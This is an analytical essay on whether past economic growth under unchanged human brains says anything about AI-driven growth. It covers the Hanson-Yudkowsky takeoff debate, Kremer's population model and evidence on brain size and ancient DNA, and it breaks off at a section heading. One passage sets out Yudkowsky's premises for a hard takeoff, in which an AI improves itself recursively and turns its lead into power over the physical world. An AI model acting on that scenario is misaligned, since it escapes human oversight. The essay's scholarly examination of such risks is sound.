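# What economic growth under unchanged human brains can show about the returns to greater intelligence

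## What is the argument from unchanged brains?

World economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice, first when people took up farming about ten thousand years ago and again when they industrialised about two centuries ago. Forecasters often start from this record when they estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth. The argument from unchanged brains is an objection to this starting point. The first farmers and the builders of the first steam engines had much the same brains, so the record covers only the growth that one kind of mind can produce and includes no case like machines that could redesign their own minds.

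Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has made versions of the argument since the 1990s. His chief opponent, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, thinks past accelerations are still the best guide available.

### Good's hypothesis and the idea of a takeoff

The dispute goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. According to a note of his, reproduced in flyingpenguin's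 blog post *Good 1964*, he had finished a first draft by April 1963, after talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

Much of the later argument is about whether "unquestionably" is justified. Even if a machine could design a better machine, each improvement might take longer than the one before.

Writers on AI call the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished "hard" from "soft" takeoffs in a message included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues' *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), and writers still use both terms. At the hard end, Yudkowsky (2013) allows in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that going from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take years or months, but also days or even seconds. Hanson expects a slower change, but he has still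 predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with roughly fifteen years at present. Both men expect an enormous change, but they disagree about whether past growth gives any measure of it.

### Four things growth could come from

An economy can grow because people know more, such as how to breed wheat or build an engine. It can also grow because they have accumulated more capital, such as tools, buildings and roads, or because there are more people. Hanson's early model, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), traces growth to the supply of investment capital and to the technology that creates demand for it. He estimated from historical trends that a much faster mode of growth might begin in about 150 years.

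The fourth possible source is better minds. Brain hardware is the inherited size, speed and learning machinery of the brain, as distinct from what a person learns with it. A child who learns algebra gains knowledge without changing the brain hardware she was born with. Better hardware might matter a great deal or very little. The returns to intelligence are how much more discovery or output results when the minds doing the work become more capable, all else equal.

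Good's hypothesis also depends on what Yudkowsky calls cognitive reinvestment, in which thinkers use the products of their thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more of the thinking. This differs from merely copying minds, as in Hanson's model of an economy of "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains that firms could multiply as fast as they could buy computers. In this report's terms, an em economy has a vastly larger population but the same quality of mind. Yudkowsky objects that Hanson's model leaves out nearly everything interesting about an intelligence explosion, because he expects larger or faster minds to be worth more than extra minds, and better-designed minds to be worth more still. He offers that ranking as an informal impression and admits that there is little solid data on how human intelligence would scale with added neurons.

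### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. The accelerations of economic growth so far came from more knowledge, more capital and more people.
2. Human brain hardware stayed nearly constant throughout.
3. So the record contains no case of cognitive reinvestment, in which people turned the gains from thinking into better minds.
4. So the record is weak evidence about what cognitive reinvestment would yield.

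The best short statement of the argument is in Yudkowsky's 2013 report. He writes that all the returns on agriculture, science and computers came "without any ability of humans to reinvest technological dividends" in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for their neural circuitry. Elsewhere he credits all known technological progress to "essentially constant human brain architectures". He acknowledges theories that people have kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but answers that no such change comes close to altering the brain's basic plan, which is a volume of about 1,250 cubic centimetres with the same major parts wired together.

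The argument depends mainly on premise 2. If brain hardware did not change, growth must have had other sources, and nobody can have succeeded in reinvesting the proceeds in better hardware. Premise 1 adds support, because if knowledge, capital and population can explain the accelerations, there is no need to assume a hidden improvement in brains. The word "nearly" in premise 2 also matters, because if brains had improved even slightly and growth had moved with them, the record would contain a small natural experiment in greater intelligence.

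A critic can accept all of this history and still reject step 4, because the move from 3 to 4 assumes that what people have learned about improving tools, firms and bodies of knowledge does not carry over to improving minds. Hanson rejects this assumption, and did so before Yudkowsky put the argument into its present form.

### From a mailing list to a technical report

By November 1996 Yudkowsky and Hanson were already arguing on the email list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Yudkowsky had claimed that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, so that "everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that this depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder as intelligence rises. It might become harder so fast that smarter beings take longer over each improvement, and he thought people knew far too little to rule this out.

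Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered with a calculation. Suppose that human researchers double the power of computers every two years, and that the researchers then run on those computers themselves. The first doubling takes two years and makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computing power would be infinite after four years. The sum is correct, but it assumes that each doubling takes the researchers the same amount of thinking as the last, which is the assumption Hanson questioned.

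The premise about brains became explicit in September 1998. Vinge had written, in the essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that progress would be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea, that thirteen did, and that an open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. On the 18th, Hanson quoted an essay by Yudkowsky on the list. The essay repeated the doubling arithmetic and added that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the familiar pace of computer improvement.

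Hanson had raised the same fact eleven days earlier for the opposite purpose. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years to about 1900 with no change in the cycle speed of the processors, meaning brains, and that it hardly quickened over the following century, when computers became enormously faster. This is good evidence that growth can accelerate without faster hardware, but much weaker evidence that faster hardware would add little, since a process can have more than one cause. Hal Finney made roughly this reply on the list. Hanson conceded that powerful computers could make "a difference", but doubted it would be large enough to produce the very rapid growth Vinge described.

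The 1998 exchange was mainly a disagreement about analogy. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, asked where Yudkowsky got his conclusions if not from other cases of growing intelligence. People have been improving themselves for a very long time, he wrote, and they are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors by a six-year-old's standard, which is how much someone knows and can do. He concluded from that experience that people make the easy improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter when they come to the later ones. He also observed that the whole world economy improves together, mostly through many small gains, and asked why a lone AI should find a long run of big, easy ones.

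Yudkowsky (1998), replying under the same title, said that an AI rewriting itself would differ in structure from human history, where one thing improves another, as when evolution improves people or people improve their tools. The AI would be improving itself, and he said that nature contains no example of that. On 17 September Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, listed ten processes, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, scientific progress and recent world economic growth, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky (1998) answered "None, of course" in a further message, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, and added that the analogies in favour of an explosion were as worthless as those against it.

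He did not keep to this very well. His earlier reply had relied on the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and the effects of writing and the printing press, and Hanson complained about the inconsistency. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, also wanted precise meanings for "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" before he would count the case as a technical argument, and suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can command. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, quotes a toy case from Hanson that illustrates the underlying worry. An AI has a list of ideas for improving its own code, each of which either fails or yields a gain of 10%. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it has tried the easiest and most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder and less likely to work. Neither man had the facts needed to determine which effect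 is stronger.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, disputed premise 2. Engineers use chips to design faster chips and then use those to design the next ones, he wrote, and even paper increases how much a person can keep in mind. He asked in what sense such minds are "unenhanced". If software and paper count as parts of the mind, history contains many cases of cognitive reinvestment, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive when the earlier ones had been only exponential. The definition of brain hardware given above counts chip-design software as knowledge and capital, so his objection does not refute premise 2. But the definition does not settle how much of a mind's capability comes from its hardware.

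Yudkowsky told the list that he had meant the doubling arithmetic as an illustration, not a forecast. His point was only that once technology can enhance intelligence, "you are no longer dealing with the *human* progress curve".

A decade later, Yudkowsky (2008) stated the premise about brains more carefully in a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He grants that people practise, learn, and use discoveries to make further discoveries, but argues that they have not rewritten the brain, which is where discoveries come from. Late that year he and Hanson resumed the argument in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013; "foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until it can take over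 the world. He wrote that no more than three such episodes of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate. Yudkowsky commented that farming "sets too low a standard" for the comparison.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak "recursivity", his word for how fast a competitor's output becomes a new input or a change in the competitor's own structure. Engelbart's tools improved while their users' brains stayed the same. The case fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for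 one over the other.

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky put the argument in terms that economists would recognise. He countered Hanson's outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, with Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern may fail once the conditions that produced it change.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Step 4 is a modest conclusion. If it is right, growth history has little bearing on how fast an economy would grow once minds could improve minds. Someone who accepts it therefore cannot cite the past two centuries as a reason to expect either a gradual or a sudden takeoff.

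Yudkowsky's 2013 report then goes further, arguing that an AI's growth should run "sharply above human growth curves" because the AI can reinvest in its own mind. He presents this as a summary of the case for one of three stances, and says that whether each argument leads to its scenario is open to dispute. The claim about AI growth differs from step 4, and premises 1 to 3 are not enough to support it.

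Another stance in the report, the "intelligence fizzle", shows the gap in the argument. Suppose that thinking about how to think better yields only logarithmic gains. An AI invests 1,000 units of mental work in itself and gains 3 units (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000). It then invests all 1,003 units and gains 3.0013. Another round gives 3.0013 again, to four decimal places, so the process has stalled. Every step of the argument holds in such a world, yet there is no explosion. Brains never changed and nobody ever reinvested in better minds, so growth history is a poor guide to what happens when somebody does.

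A weaker claim, between these two, is that people who gain a new thing to invest in and lose none of the old ones should be able to do at least as well as before. Yudkowsky relies on something like this when he says that research "ought to go substantially faster" if researchers could reinvest in their own speed. But the claim doesn't support the word "substantially", because a new option can add nothing.

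To argue for a hard takeoff, he states additional premises. He assumes that an AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, using computing power it already has or can quickly obtain, without waiting for new chip factories. He also assumes that it can keep reinvesting those gains until it is far ahead of humans at solving problems, and that it can turn that lead into power over the physical world. He supports these premises with other evidence, chiefly from human evolution, where he finds no sign of diminishing returns, and from psychological research that makes the human mind look badly designed. He concedes that his model yields only vague qualitative predictions.

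The argument therefore depends on several questions that its premises leave open. What made growth speed up, if brains did not improve? Have human minds really stayed the same, given writing, schooling and any evolution since farming began? Can we learn anything about the benefits of changing brain hardware from data in which it hardly varied, or could the timing of past accelerations be used to predict the next one, whatever its cause? If growth history is not enough, could differences between humans and apes, or among people, provide the missing evidence? Would better minds get much further than human researchers if they had to wait for the same experiments and factories?

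## What made growth speed up if brains did not improve?

The simplest answer is that there were more people. Anyone might think of something useful, and everybody else can then copy it, so a larger population should make discoveries faster even if nobody is cleverer. If those discoveries feed more people, who make further discoveries, growth can speed up without any change in brains. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) modelled this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and compared the model with a million years of population estimates.

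### Kremer's model

Kremer starts with a world that lives off a fixed amount of land. Its output depends on its level of technology, A, and on its population, p. Twice as many people produce less than twice as much, because they have to share the same fields. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then

output = A × p^(2/3)

Dividing by p shows that income per person is A ÷ p^(1/3). Better technology raises income and crowding lowers it.

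The model then adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus. When income is above subsistence, the population grows until crowding has pushed income back down, and when income is below subsistence the population shrinks. In the simplest version this adjustment is immediate, so income always equals the subsistence level, s. Setting A ÷ p^(1/3) equal to s and rearranging gives

p = (A ÷ s)³

To support twice as many people at the same income, technology has to improve by about 26%, because 1.26 cubed is about 2. The same cubic relationship means that population grows three times as fast as technology.

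The last piece is an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of people looking for them and the stock of ideas they already have. Kremer gives each person the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and assumes that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Better brains would raise g, as would better schools or laws, but in this simple version Kremer holds g constant. Combining the pieces gives

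growth rate of population = 3 × g × p

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, but here the rate rises in proportion to the population. The result is a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

If every billion people add half a percentage point to annual population growth, which is close to Kremer's estimate, a world of 100 million people grows by 0.05% a year at first and takes 1,000 years to reach 200 million. The next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on. At a constant 0.05%, every doubling would take nearly 1,400 years. The population would become infinite after 2,000 years, the sum of the doubling times 1,000 + 500 + 250 + ….

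Doubling times also shrink in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, where each doubling takes half as long as the last because the researchers run on ever faster computers. In Kremer's model, they shrink because there are more researchers, though none thinks faster than their ancestors did. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not evidence, on their own, that minds are improving.

Actual population growth was less regular than the curve. In Kremer's figures, the world's population was 100 million in 500 BC. From there the example gives 200 million in about AD 500, which is nearly right, and 400 million in about AD 1000, when the actual figure was nearer 265 million. The simple model leaves out plagues, wars and collapsing empires. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population data in 1960. In what Kremer presumes was a joke, they announced that the world's population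 would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The long population record

Kremer's series contains 37 population growth rates between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. For 10,000 BC to 1900, he relies on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. If the pace of technological progress had been unrelated to population, population size should not be linked to later population growth. Kremer found that an extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points of additional annual growth, and that population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

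The series begins with *Homo erectus*, whom Kremer includes because they made tools, so its earliest part covers a period when brains changed a great deal. Kremer suggests biological evolution as one possible reason why the earliest growth rates do not quite match the later pattern. But his result does not depend on that period, since the estimate is almost the same, at 0.54 percentage points per billion people, when he drops all data before 200 BC.

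The fit is less impressive than 92% suggests, because the high growth rates of recent centuries dominate the calculation. When Kremer gives long periods more weight than short ones, the share of variation explained falls to 62%, although the slope stays at about 0.50. He also reports that some exponential functions of the calendar date fit well enough to make population redundant as an explanation, though he can think of few economic quantities that grew that way.

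One alternative is that existing technology speeds up further technological progress, and population grows as a result. Kremer calculates that, to reproduce the population record without any contribution from the number of inventors, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. The level of technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have increased about eightfold, but no such increase occurred. Kremer admits that the population data cannot rule out an effect that was this strong until recently and then weakened, but he finds this implausible because modern science should make one discovery more likely to lead to another.

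### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's model does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. He points out that Belgium is rich because Belgians can use technology invented elsewhere. To isolate the effect of population size, he needed regions that could not copy from one another. The end of the last ice age created such regions around 10,000 BC, when rising seas flooded several land bridges and nearly ended contact between five parts of the world. If these regions started with similar technology and similar population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors.

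| Region | Land (thousand km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84,000 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38,400 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7,700 | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.7 | none | 0 |

Around 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. The Australians were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in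 120 with Flinders Island included.

Archaeologists have found that the ancestors of the Tasmanians made bone tools and that later generations lost the skill. The island's population of a few thousand may have been too small to keep every craft alive, which would explain the loss without any change in brains.

Five regions are a small sample, however, and they differed in more than size. For instance, they had different wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which could have produced a similar ranking. The model also predicts the ranking better than the magnitudes. To account for population growth in Eurasia and Africa, Kremer needs about 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, more than six times the figure from the long population series. Even then, the model gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in his table. He suggests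 several possible reasons, including underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC, but he also allows that his simple equations may be the problem.

Prehistory also supports the idea that brains alone do not determine growth. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technology progressed very slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Some archaeologists think that modern brains are only about 40,000 years old, but even then people had them for some 30,000 years before farming began. In Kremer's model, the delay results from the small number of people alive.

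### A smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Kremer describes one continuous acceleration. Other scholars think that growth was slow and irregular for most of history and jumped once or twice, with the Industrial Revolution as the clearest case. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century, and concluded against it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

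The published series contain less independent data than their number suggests. DeLong (1998) built a series for world output from Kremer's population figures and from income estimates that Angus Maddison had compiled for the years since 1820. For earlier years, DeLong estimated income from a relation between income and population growth that seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950 (Hanson 2000). Hanson's own study of past accelerations uses DeLong's output series. Maddison's later work is not independent either. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), all his estimates for the years before 1500 draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones. So a chart of ancient output that agrees with Kremer's chart of ancient population adds little new evidence.

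*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870 in England, which has better records than most places. From 1300 to 1450 repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose, as one would expect with more land for each worker. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. If people had become more productive, the same number of workers should have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity had not grown before 1600. They estimate that it then rose by about 2% a decade until 1800, and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

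This looks more like a late start to growth than a long, smooth rise. But the growth implied by Kremer's world figures for 1200 to 1500 is so slow that it lies within the margin of error of the English estimate. The English evidence counts more strongly against his assumption that population adjusts immediately. Bouscasse and colleagues find that the population took more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague, so wages could stay above their old level for generations. This delay matters for the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, though hardly at all over a hundred thousand years.

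Whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps matters less for the argument from unchanged brains than for forecasting. More people with the same brains would be enough to explain a smooth speedup, but if growth jumped, something else must have changed at the same time.

### Did the Industrial Revolution need better brains?

Historians have proposed many explanations. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, emphasises what he calls useful knowledge. Craftsmen had always invented things, but they seldom knew why a technique worked, so improvements to it soon stopped. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Mokyr argues, European scholars and craftsmen began to collect tested facts about nature, publish them and write to one another across borders. A mechanic with a problem could increasingly find out what others had learned about it. This explanation does not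 require better brains. In Kremer's terms, research productivity per person rose because people had more knowledge to build on and could find it more easily.

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that wages in eighteenth-century Britain were high by international standards and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could pay for itself there when it would have lost money in France or India. This gave British inventors a stronger reason to spend years on such machines, whether or not they were cleverer than French inventors. Other historians question how strong this incentive was, because they dispute how high British wages were.

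Oded Galor of Brown University and David Weil connect Kremer's feedback with schooling. In their account, a growing population slowly speeds up technological change. Once technology changes fast enough, education becomes worthwhile because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents respond by having fewer children and giving each more schooling. The better-educated workforce speeds up technology further, while smaller families keep population growth from offsetting the gains in income. People's minds do improve, but through learning, which the definition of brain hardware excludes.

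Some economists argue that inherited change helped speed up growth. Gregory Clark, whose wage data Bouscasse and colleagues use, has argued that centuries of natural selection changed the English population, and Galor and Omer Moav have written a version of Galor's theory in which selection plays a part. The three main explanations work without selection. This is good support for the premise that knowledge, capital and population can account for the accelerations, but it does not prove that brains stayed the same.

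Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity began to grow almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the political reforms that followed the revolution cannot have started that growth. They list the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, and the expansion of trade among the plausible causes. They find that much of the extra growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came about because land became less important. With coal and steam, people no longer needed fields and forests to supply their energy, so a growing population did not depress wages as much as before.

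Kremer suggests that social and economic changes may have raised research productivity around 1800, or that a group of related inventions happened to become possible at the same time.

### When richer people stopped having more children

The population growth rate rose with population until the 1960s, when it peaked at about 2% a year. It has since fallen below 1%, whereas Kremer's estimate would imply more than 4% for today's eight billion people.

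Kremer explains the change by dropping the assumption that population adjusts immediately. As technology speeds up, births can no longer keep pace with it, so income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, people use the gain to raise more children. Beyond a certain income they have fewer, and demographers call this fall in birth rates the demographic transition. Kremer cites several theories of why it happens. For example, when wages are higher, parents, especially mothers, give up more income to spend time on children, and parents may choose to spend more on each child's education.

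This weakened the feedback behind the earlier acceleration. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes the original loop in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). More ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. From about 1880, more output in the developed countries made people richer instead of more numerous. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate of about 2% a year. Lucas's warning applies here, because a relation between population and growth that had roughly held for thousands of years failed when people changed how they responded to higher incomes.

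Davidson explains the slowdown in terms of accumulable inputs, which are inputs that increase when output increases. Before the transition, these included labour as well as capital and technology. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can make twice as much using the ideas they already have, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If the ideas improve as well, output more than doubles. Some of the additional output then goes into producing more of all three inputs, and growth accelerates. Capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating once higher output stopped leading to more workers.

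Davidson's main question is whether the world economy could be growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, roughly ten times as fast as now. He argues that if AI systems could replace human workers in both production and research, the feedback loop could resume, with more ideas leading to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. He considers several objections, including that a few hard-to-automate tasks might hold back everything else and that 30% growth is far outside anything on record. He concludes that such growth is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise see no reason to treat steady growth as permanent, and call it a "recent historical anomaly".

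The AI systems in Davidson's loop only have to do the same work as people and multiply as output grows, much like the software workers in Hanson's em economy. They do not have to be more intelligent than people. The mechanism in Kremer's model could therefore return, with rising output adding machines instead of people, and the growth record may provide some evidence about that case. How much faster discovery would go if each worker were also a better thinker is a separate question. In Kremer's equations, the answer depends on how much g would rise with better brains. He lets g vary with income in a more general version of the model, but he does not estimate the effect of better brains.

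### Where modern growth has come from

If the old feedback has weakened, something else must have kept incomes rising. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives a rough breakdown of the growth in US income per person since the 1950s, which has averaged about 2% a year.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
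| Better use of existing talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| More capital relative to output | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The figure for schooling is based on Americans' average time in education, which rose by slightly less than one year per decade in the twentieth century, and on the gain in a worker's productivity from each extra year, which is perhaps 5 to 7%. The figure for talent and resources is based mainly on a study in which Jones and three colleagues found that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans had let more people into work that suited them. Jones warns that this figure is very uncertain.

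After subtracting the other sources of growth, Jones has one percentage point left, which he attributes to new ideas. He divides this point between population growth and the rising share of people who do research. The split depends on his assumption that 1% more research effort eventually raises income by a third of 1%. With a labour force growing by 1% a year, population growth then contributes about 0.3 points, and the rising research share accounts for the remaining 0.7. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, had obtained a similar ratio, 0.38, by dividing productivity growth of 1.61% a year by research effort growth of 4.2%. Jones calls the whole exercise a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation.

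The table has no entry for better brains, but the method could hardly have detected them. Jones calculates the figure for research, 0.7, as what remains after accounting for everything else, so it would include any gain from slight improvements in researchers' brains. The breakdown shows that modern growth can be explained without better brains, which is what the argument from unchanged brains requires, but it does not measure the brains themselves.

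More than 80% of this growth came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and the share of people who work or do research cannot exceed 100%. Jones concludes that because ideas are getting harder to find, only a growing number of researchers can sustain growth in the long run, and that this number depends on population. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) warns again that the temporary sources of growth will run out.

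Jones also asks whether better researchers could substitute for more researchers. In principle they could, if their abilities kept growing exponentially. But if each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, twenty years raise it by a fixed amount, and her children will gain no more from their own twenty years. For schooling alone to sustain growth, a child whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much in every hour of class. Jones knows of essentially no evidence that this happens. This limit applies to learners who have finite lives and all start with the same ability to learn, and cognitive reinvestment would change both conditions.

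## Have human minds really stayed the same?

Growth can speed up without better brains, but brains may have improved anyway. The roughly 400 generations since farming began have been enough for natural selection to change skin colour and the ability to digest milk in some populations. Minds can also improve without inherited change. During the twentieth century, for example, people in many countries became much better at intelligence tests.

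The argument from unchanged brains is mainly about brain hardware, so inherited changes are directly relevant. Schooling, writing and computers matter only if they have the same effect as better hardware.

### Brain size since farming began

If brains have changed in size since the first farmers, they have probably become smaller. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled the brain volumes of 985 skulls from the past ten million years and looked for when the trend changed. They found that brains began to grow rapidly about 2.1 million years ago, grew more slowly from about 1.5 million years ago, and shrank abruptly within the past 3,000 years. The late date counts against farming diets or smaller bodies as explanations, because both came earlier. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people in large societies could manage with smaller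 brains because they could rely on group decisions and on knowledge stored outside their own heads.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the data could not support a reduction in brain size 3,000 years ago. Only 23 of the skulls came from the critical period, between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and these were from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of all the skulls were from the last hundred years. When they averaged modern human brain sizes by century, they found no significant change 3,000 years ago and no trend over the past 300,000 years.

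In their reply, *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) accepted that recent skulls dominated their collection, but pointed out that averaging by century can give one ancient skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones. In their revised collection, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago have an average volume of 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,304 for recent people. With other modern samples, the fall is still between 100 and 150 cubic centimetres, or about one standard deviation (about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average). They also list 19 studies from the past 90 years that report a decline, by 8.5% on average.

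This is good evidence that brains shrank, but it does not establish when. A gradual fall over 10,000 years would also make skulls from the past 3,000 years smaller, on average, than older ones.

Neither side found an increase in brain size, which is the most important point for the argument from unchanged brains. Economic growth sped up while brains stayed the same size or shrank, so larger brains cannot have caused it. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* uses the decline to argue that brain size is a poor guide to technological performance. Smaller bodies may account for a little of the decline, although one estimate in the 2021 study puts their contribution at only 22 millilitres. But skulls reveal very little about how brains were wired, and wiring could have improved while volume fell.

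### What ancient DNA shows

Geneticists can look for such changes in DNA from old bones. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. They searched for genetic variants that had steadily become more or less common, by more than migration and chance would explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. Many of the clearest cases affect immunity, skin colour or diet.

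Abilities such as reasoning depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so researchers combine them into a polygenic score. They weight each variant by how strongly it is associated with a trait among living people, then add up the weights of the variants a person carries. Akbari and colleagues calculated such scores for the ancient people. The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, the score for years of schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, with little change since. They found no trend in the score for brain volume.

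A score for schooling predicts, rather imprecisely, how long people stay in education in a modern society. It does not measure how well a brain learns, though the two overlap. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* gives a genetic correlation of more than 0.70 between schooling and general cognitive ability, high enough for researchers to use one as a stand-in for the other. But people also stay in school because they are healthy or persistent, or because their parents encourage them. Parents' genes affect the home they provide, so a variant can be associated with longer schooling without affecting the pupil's brain. In an extreme example from 1972, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. The genes for red hair would then appear to be genes for doing badly at school.

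Scores are even harder to interpret for people who lived before schools existed. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody could have measured these traits in preliterate societies. They also warn that the variants behind the three scores overlap heavily with variants that protect against diabetes. Selection may have favoured a different way of storing fat, and the schooling score may have risen as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues also split the schooling score into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part, but could not tell which part selection had favoured more.

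Migration probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend also appears when the weights for schooling come from East Asian studies, whose errors should be unrelated to the history of European populations. It appears more weakly with weights from studies that compare members of the same family. So the variants probably became more common, but it's unclear whether people became better at reasoning as a result.

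The change was small even on generous assumptions. Suppose the score accounts for a tenth of the variance in test results among people today. One standard deviation of the score would then correspond to about a third of a standard deviation in results (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32), or roughly five IQ points. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations would mean a gain of three or four points in 10,000 years. Tripling this to allow for genetic influences that the score misses gives about ten points.

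The timing is a bigger problem for explaining growth this way. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 27 times its average rate between the year 1 and 1600, and this increase came after the scores had levelled off. In Kremer's simplest equation, better brains could produce the increase without a larger population only if research productivity per person had also risen 27-fold.

The start of farming is harder to test, because selection after farming began cannot explain why it began. But people in the Americas started farming independently, after rising seas had nearly cut them off from Eurasia, so an improvement in brains that arose in one region after that could not have spread to the other. Both regions did have the warmer, steadier climate that followed the last ice age.

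These results describe change over time within West Eurasia only. They provide no basis for ranking populations, because scores based on one population predict poorly in others.

### Selection in the opposite direction

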